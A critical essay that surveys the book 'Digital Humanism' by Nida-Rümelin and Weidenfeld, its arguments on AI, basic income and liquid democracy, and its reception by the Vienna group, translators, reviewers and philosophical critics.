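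Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think the danger is that no person is behind the letters. The company appeared to insist on its interests, but nobody there had decided to do so. They therefore demand that machine-written letters be labelled and that speaking to a human being become a basic human right. They also want companies to be required to say whether a customer is dealing with a person or a program.

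The labelling rule needs refining now that many office workers draft letters with a chatbot, and the book's own theory of meaning suggests how. If what matters is that somebody means a letter's contents, an employee who reads a draft, agrees with it and signs it has supplied the intention. Only letters that nobody has checked would need the label.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also call for new laws on product responsibility. They complain that large technology companies leave customers to solve technical problems among themselves in online forums, and they think the companies are too dominant for competition to change this. Their diagnosis is convincing, but they don't say which failures a company should have to pay for or how quickly it should have to respond.

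In chapter 18, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They doubt that digitalization will destroy jobs on balance, because productivity has grown slowly since about 2004. If they were wrong, and productivity doubled in ten years while the economy grew by 50%, they calculate that the economy would need only 75% as much labour as before (1.5 divided by 2). They would respond with shorter hours, sabbaticals, further training and easier movement between family life and employment. They argue that a basic income would require very high taxes and tempt young people to stay out of work until their qualifications lost value, which would split society into those with jobs and those living on the payment.

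A supporter of basic income can answer that people would keep the payment when they took a job, whereas means-tested benefits shrink as earnings rise. In that respect, basic income gives people more reason to work than the benefits it would replace. It would also help pay for the sabbaticals the authors want. Their worry about long absences from work is still serious, but they would need evidence that a basic income makes such absences more common.

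### Liquid democracy and the voting cycle

Chapter 17 is about liquid democracy, a mixture of direct and representative democracy. On each issue, citizens can vote online themselves or delegate their vote. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld concede that the internet has removed an old objection to direct democracy, that millions of people can't meet in one place. Their own objection comes from the mathematics of voting.

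Suppose that three factions have to choose between X, Y and Z, and that any two of them form a majority. Faction A ranks the options X, Y, Z, faction B ranks them Z, X, Y, and faction C ranks them Y, Z, X. A and B then prefer X to Y, A and C prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X. Every option loses to one of the others, so the order of the votes decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
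|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| X against Z | Z | Z against Y | Y |

When majority preferences form a cycle, a chair who wants a particular option to win only has to keep it out of the first vote. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld add two theorems from the 20th century. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking can meet four modest conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule allows every individual ranking, gives no one the power to dictate the result, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options without regard to a third. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any non-dictatorial voting rule with at least three possible results, some voter can sometimes gain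 by voting insincerely.

All of this also applies to parliaments. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld warn that cycles become more likely with more voters and more options, but the number of voters makes little difference. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle among three options is about 5.6% with three voters and about 8.8% with millions.

They reply that parliaments have ways to avoid the problem. A governing coalition agrees on one proposal, so there are rarely several that could win a majority. But in their example, the result would then depend on which two factions formed the coalition, much as it depended on the order of the votes.

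Their better argument is about responsibility. A member of parliament who has argued for a bill has to explain a vote against it, whereas nobody can ask thousands of people why they clicked yes or no. Supporters of liquid democracy could partly meet this objection by making delegates publish their votes and reasons, but citizens who voted for themselves would still not have to explain their votes to anyone.

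Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also mention the German district of Friesland, which introduced liquid democracy in 2012 and gave it up four years later because too few people used it. They think people probably sensed that such a system would make politics less rational. They offer no evidence for this, and lack of time or interest would explain the low use just as well. They conclude that digital tools should involve more citizens in public debate but only supplement representative democracy. The argument about responsibility supports that conclusion much better than the theorems do.

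### What the Vienna group asks for

Six of the Manifesto's eleven principles are about universities, research, professional responsibility and teaching. The other five call for technology that promotes democracy and inclusion, for privacy and free speech, for effective regulation based on public debate, for action against monopolies, and for humans to make the decisions where human rights are at stake.

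On monopolies, the group writes that regulators "need to intervene" to restore competition, because concentrated market power stifles innovation. CAIML's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, an undated plain-language version from a research centre at TU Wien, has the blunter heading "Break up unhealthy tech monopolies", but under it the group asks only that regulators be ready to act. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also think the technology companies are too powerful, but they want the law to give customers more rights against the companies and don't call for breaking them up.

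The manifesto's principle on decisions requires that humans continue to make, and answer for, any decision that could affect individual or collective human rights. Automated systems "should only support human decision making, not replace it". The book's proposed right to reach a person is different. If a welfare office used software to refuse someone a benefit, the Vienna group would object even if the office had a helpful telephone line. The book's proposal is meant for cases like the mistaken insurance contract, which hardly raises a question of human rights.

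The Vienna principle is hard to apply to decisions that companies make in huge numbers. Every time a social network removes a post, it affects someone's freedom of expression, and no company could have a person consider each case properly. Officials may also simply approve whatever the software recommends. The group's demand for accountability helps only if those officials have the time and authority to disagree.

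The two texts also differ on schools. The Vienna group wants children to learn computer science, along with its effects on society, as early as possible. In chapter 16, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that practice in using digital products is not a proper school subject because the products change too quickly. They would rather teach judgement and a shared body of knowledge. The two aims are compatible, since the principles of computer science last much longer than any product, but a school with only one free hour a week would have to choose between them.

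### Minds, regulation and ownership

The media theorist Christian Fuchs published a third version of the idea in 2022, also under the title *Digital Humanism*. His version is a Marxist critique of capitalism. He argues that companies profit from people's data and online activity, and that people lose control over technology they help to create. He therefore favours platforms run as public services or as co-operatives owned by their users.

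The book and the Manifesto differ most on whether digital humanism needs a theory of mind. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld build theirs on the claim that software only simulates thought. The Manifesto has no such theory, and states that machines already surpass people at many tasks in speed, precision and "even analytic deduction". It reserves decisions for humans because someone has to be accountable, not because machines would decide badly. This argument has the considerable advantage that it doesn't become weaker as AI improves.

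The Vienna Manifesto doesn't explain why software couldn't be accountable itself. In chapter 2, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld mention a 2017 draft report in the European Parliament that proposed a legal status for robots as "electronic persons". They can reply to this proposal that a system without reasons or intentions has nothing to answer for. The Vienna group would need its own argument, perhaps that electronic persons would let companies escape liability.

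Prem partly agrees with the book when he makes "Machines are not people" one of his five principles of digital humanism. Yet he admits that it is still hard to draw a clear line between the two. He suggests focusing less on features that only humans have and more on the relationships people form with technology, which would make the book's arguments about the mind less important.

Fuchs needs a theory of human beings more than a theory of machines, because he has to explain what capitalism prevents people from being. His main disagreement with the book and the Vienna group is about what has gone wrong. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld blame the Silicon Valley ideology, which they consider a false picture of humans and machines. The Vienna group focuses on better design and regulation, and Fuchs focuses on ownership.

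The insurance story is awkward for the book because a company can close its telephone lines to save wages without holding any view about whether computers think. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld partly recognise this when they ask for new laws instead of trying to change the managers' philosophy. Prem's account of the Vienna group also gives Fuchs some support. He reports that companies have begun to adopt digital humanism but interpret it mainly as user-friendly design, and that they find it harder to accept limits on their own power.

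Public ownership is no guarantee either. The Australian government's automated Robodebt scheme sent hundreds of thousands of people unlawful demands to repay welfare benefits, though no private owner profited from them. Fuchs can answer that he wants democratic control, not just state ownership. But the people who received those demands needed much the same things as the insurance customer: an official who could stop the process and a law that held someone responsible for it.

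## Translations, reviews, citations and criticism outside Germany

The Milan publisher FrancoAngeli released Giovanni Battista Demarta's Italian translation from the German, *Umanesimo digitale*, in 2019, three years before the English edition. It kept the original subtitle about an ethics for the age of artificial intelligence. In the English preface, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that "digital humanism" has become a very popular phrase in Italy because of this translation.

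In *Digital man?*, Fondazione Pirelli, the tyre maker's foundation, recommends the translation as a way between fear of machines and excitement about them. But Italians also got the phrase "digital humanism" from other sources. Serrano, Striano and Umbrello (2024), who work in Turin and Paris, build on Doueihi in *Digital humanism as a bottom-up ethics* and compare their approach with the Vienna Manifesto. Their aim of challenging "the widespread belief in the existence of intelligent machines" sounds like Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's, but they pursue it by examining the metaphors people use for technology.

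*Per un umanesimo digitale*, an article in the Italian Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica*, uses Searle's Chinese Room and the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the book does. Both examples are so common that the overlap is little evidence of the book's influence. The book probably helped spread the phrase "digital humanism" in Italy, but the preface gives it too much credit.

### Spain and the European Union

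In the preface, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also mention Spain and the EU, but they claim only a shared vocabulary, not influence. They write that the Spanish government supports organisations that help entrepreneurs understand a "human-centred" digital transformation, and that the EU wants digital technology to serve people. Two footnotes support the claim. One cites a Spanish government document called *Fostering Digital Humanism*, which they consulted in April 2022, so it predates the English edition, published that September. The other cites a European Commission page on its digital priorities for 2019 to 2024.

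Prem mentions other official uses of the phrase, which he counts as successes of the movement that grew out of the Vienna Manifesto. The Austrian coalition agreement of 2020 lists digital humanism as a topic, and the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed a declaration on it in June 2021. The EU then called for a project on digital humanism in its 2023–24 work programme for digital technology, industry and space. Prem may be a little partial, as a member of the Vienna group, but we can't tell from the phrase alone which book, if any, the officials had read.

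### A class in Bogotá translates the book

The Spanish translation began in November 2022, two months after Springer released the English e-book. Rocío Rueda Ortiz and Claudia Rozo Sandoval chose the book in a doctoral seminar on digital culture and education at the Universidad Pedagógica Nacional in Bogotá. Teachers and students divided up the chapters, translated them from English with the help of programs such as DeepL, and revised the results. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld granted the rights, as the no-derivatives licence required, and the university published *Humanismo digital* in 2026. The contents page credits a commentator as well as a translator for 19 of the 21 chapters.

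Some of the errors in the Spanish translation affect ideas that the book's case against strong AI depends on. The contents page gives chapter 3 as "Estimulación digital de las emociones" (digital stimulation of emotions), where the English title has "simulations". In the introduction, the authors warn that belief in conscious software may one day look like animism, which means crediting lifeless things with a soul. The Spanish text defines animism as the "ensimismamiento" (self-absorption) of things without a soul, which makes no sense. Chapter 9 is called "Sin comparabilidad ética" (without ethical comparability), which repeats the misleading English title in a third language.

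The Colombian editors sympathize with the book's attack on Silicon Valley but not with its humanism. Rueda Ortiz and Rozo Sandoval argue that the state of the planet requires people to stop putting the human being at the centre. They also object that most critics of digitalization, too, tell a story centred on Europe and the global north, in which poorer countries appear mainly as suppliers of minerals and data and as markets. In his prologue, Juan Carlos Amador adds that European humanism long justified colonization as a way of civilising "barbarians". He asks whether digital humanism can escape this history, though he thinks the book could contribute to a conversation between European and Latin American critics.

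Nida-Rümelin partly answers the historical charge in a guest article for bidt, where he counts Confucianism and Buddhism among the ancient forms of humanism and says that all of these forms share a trust in people's ability to reason. This presents humanism as less European but doesn't address concerns about mining regions.

A better answer is the principle that nobody may offset one person's loss with another's gain. If miners ruin their health so that people elsewhere can have cheap phones, the buyers' benefit doesn't compensate the miners. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could therefore condemn the arrangement however large the total benefit is. They don't apply the principle to supply chains, and the book would be stronger if they did. The objection about other living things is harder to meet. The authors accept that higher mammals have minds, but their ethics is about people who can give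 and weigh reasons.

### Two reviews and the problem with counting

Tan Meng Yoe of Monash University Malaysia reviewed the English edition in 2023 and liked its use of film best. Tan argues that films capture how a culture feels about AI at a given time and give readers an easy way into the philosophy. Tan singles out the treatment of friendship in *I, Robot* and *Ex Machina*, and accepts the authors' view that the scenes of robot destruction in *A.I.* are about racism.

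Tan mainly complains that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld criticise the Silicon Valley ideology only in general terms. Specific cases would have brought out the contrast between digital humanism and what the technology companies offer. Tan excuses the omission as outside the book's scope, which seems too generous. Even a composite portrait of an ideology needs some evidence, which speeches, advertisements and company documents could have supplied.

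The second review, written by Melkonyan and Mkrtchyan in 2025, is from Yerevan State University in Armenia. They credit the book with a programme for international information law, including recommendations on maritime law, humanitarian law and the United Nations, but no chapter of *Digital Humanism* is about any of these. They cite the chapter on simulated emotions, which is about pain and other minds, for the claim that humans are biologically unique mainly because they can accumulate, analyse and transmit information. They also refer to "the author of this book", although it has two. The review reads like an account of some other study with references to this book added, so it is very little evidence of how Armenian readers received the book.

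Melkonyan and Mkrtchyan list the book's chapters as separate works in their bibliography, so an index that counts chapters would record this one confused review as several citations. A search by title can also return two other works from 2022 with the same main title, a book by Fuchs and a collection edited by Marta Bertolaso and colleagues. A citation count is only useful if it goes by the book's own identifier and treats all the chapters together.

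Access figures are just as easy to misread. In his article for bidt, whose links date from May 2024, Nida-Rümelin mentions a "digital print run of almost half a million". That figure refers to the Vienna group's two Springer anthologies, not to his book with Weidenfeld. The open-access library OAPEN has offered *Digital Humanism* since 14 October 2022, and an Indonesian university library lists the book with a link to OAPEN's copy. The listing shows that people in Indonesia can get the book free of charge, but not whether anyone there has opened it. Download totals would be better evidence, but Springer offers each chapter as a separate file, so one person downloading the whole book could account for 21 downloads.

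### "Conservative, not to say reactionary"

The harshest scholarly criticism comes from Lucci and Osti (2024), two philosophers at the University of Turin. *Exit (digital) humanity* is written in English but discusses the German paperback of 2023. They start from Martin Heidegger's remark that every humanism presupposes some view of what a human being is. They look for this view in Doueihi, the Vienna Manifesto, and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, and find Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld the most conservative, "not to say reactionary".

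Lucci and Osti mainly criticise the authors' claim in the 2023 preface that digital technologies don't change the essence of human beings and are "merely tools for shaping our lives". They take this to mean that no technology can act back on people and change how they feel and perceive. Their counterexample is the Neolithic period, when people began to settle. Humans have lived in settlements for only about 5% of our species' roughly 200,000 years. Skeletons from early large settlements are clearly shorter than Palaeolithic ones, and average height recovered only in the 19th century. On this view, much of what humanists regard as human nature, such as having a fixed home and neighbours, is the result of one historical change.

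Part of this criticism does not apply to the book. In the introduction, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld compare the digital revolution to the Neolithic change to farming and to the machine age of the 19th century, so they clearly don't think that technology leaves life unchanged. They can reply that farmers were shorter and sicker than hunters but could act for reasons just as hunters could, and that they mean this ability by the essence of a human being.

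"Merely tools" is still a bad phrase for Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's purposes. They want schools to teach judgement, so they must think that people can become better or worse at it. If so, a technology that takes over more and more decisions could weaken the ability they want to protect. Digital humanism should include this worry, and the word "merely" makes it sound unnecessary.

Lucci and Osti also criticize the book's wording, and some of their complaints are fair. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call the robot in *Ex Machina* "an intelligent autistic". This uses a diagnosis as an insult and weakens their argument, because they want to show that the robot has no feelings, and autistic people do have them. They also write that anyone who can't tell reality from fiction must ultimately receive a diagnosis of psychosis. Lucci and Osti object that this treats a rival view of virtual worlds as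 an illness. Someone who thinks that an assault on an avatar can do real harm can still tell the virtual world from the real one, and that view should be answered with an argument.

Other complaints are weaker. Lucci and Osti read the claim that parents have special duties to their own children as a defence of the family based on blood. But in the same passage, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that a teacher has special duties to her own pupils. Their point is about roles, and it would apply equally to adoptive parents.

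The political criticism is that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld take the citizen of a modern, capitalist, liberal state as the model of a human being. Lucci and Osti quote their claims that "optimization calculations" are incompatible with the German constitution and that individual rights come before maximising what Lucci and Osti translate as the "user sum". That phrase makes little sense, and the German they quote, *Nutzersumme*, is almost certainly a slip for *Nutzensumme*, the sum of utility. With that correction, the sentence is an ordinary objection to utilitarianism, since people in any country can object to being sacrificed for others' benefit. Still, one country's constitution can't show that an ethical principle is right, and readers elsewhere have reason to ask for an argument that doesn't rely on it.

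### Friendlier critics in Vienna

The Viennese philosopher Ludwig Nagl (2022), writing in *Digital Technology*, agrees with the book that algorithms are tools and need political control. But he finds Nida-Rümelin's theory of structural rationality "quite problematic". On this theory, an action is rational if it fits into a larger pattern of action that the person has good reason to follow. To improve the book's ethics, Nagl would rather rely on Barbara Herman's work on moral judgement and Allen Wood's on human dignity, both of which develop Kant's ethics. He submitted the essay in October 2021, so he must have used an earlier edition than the English one.

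Nagl's own argument uses what Kant called imperatives of skill, which are instructions for reaching a goal, whether or not the goal is good. In Kant's example, a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions. Nagl thinks algorithms carry out only imperatives of this kind. Unlike the argument from Gödel, this doesn't require him to find mathematics that computers can't do.

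One objection is that software can at least sort goals into permitted and forbidden ones, since chatbots now often refuse to help poisoners. Nagl could answer that the developers chose the rule, and that the program lacks autonomy in Kant's sense because it never made the rule its own. But people also get their first moral rules from others. The difference would have to be that people can later examine those rules and accept them for themselves, so Nagl needs to show that no program could do this.

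In the journal *Existenz*, Noller borrows from Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's position to distinguish his own from others. He seeks a middle position between a weak simulation of human intelligence and a full duplication of it. The book offers no such position, so he takes a method from it and reaches a different result.

Two papers in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* criticise digital humanism more generally. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *A conceptual analysis and an argument*, describes himself as its "critical friend" and wants a more political and less human-centred version. He divides digital humanism into six components:

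- a picture of humans as different from machines
- human control over technology
- design based on human values
- education across disciplines
- a community of digital humanists
- political reform

Coeckelbergh takes his political examples from the Vienna Manifesto and Fuchs, but the first component fits Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld best. He calls it a "negative anthropology", since it defines humans by what they are not, and traces it back at least to Descartes. Such a definition is weak because it becomes outdated as machines improve, as happened to the book's remarks about picture puzzles and chatbots. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also offer a positive definition, based on authorship. This criticism would apply less to them if they had spent more of the book on that definition and less on what software gets wrong.

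Prem's paper partly defends digital humanism. He admits that people have long criticised humanism as male, white and colonial, and as indifferent to animals and the environment. He replies that digital humanism takes these objections seriously and is therefore a "critical post-humanism". He rejects the kind of post-humanism that expects a superintelligence to make people obsolete.

However, Prem sees a paradox in the idea. Computer science offers a model of practically everything, including living beings, which suggests that humans and machines are equivalent. Yet digital humanists want to shape this technology while insisting on a special place for humans. In addition to people's relationships with technology, he suggests focusing on kindness and care, which he connects with the Latin word *humanitas*. Here he cites the textbook chapter by Nida-Rümelin and Winter, and he uses Nida-Rümelin's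 essay on AI as his example of the debate about distinctive human features. An ethics of care would still need an account of who can be hurt or neglected, which for machines again raises the question of whether they have feelings.
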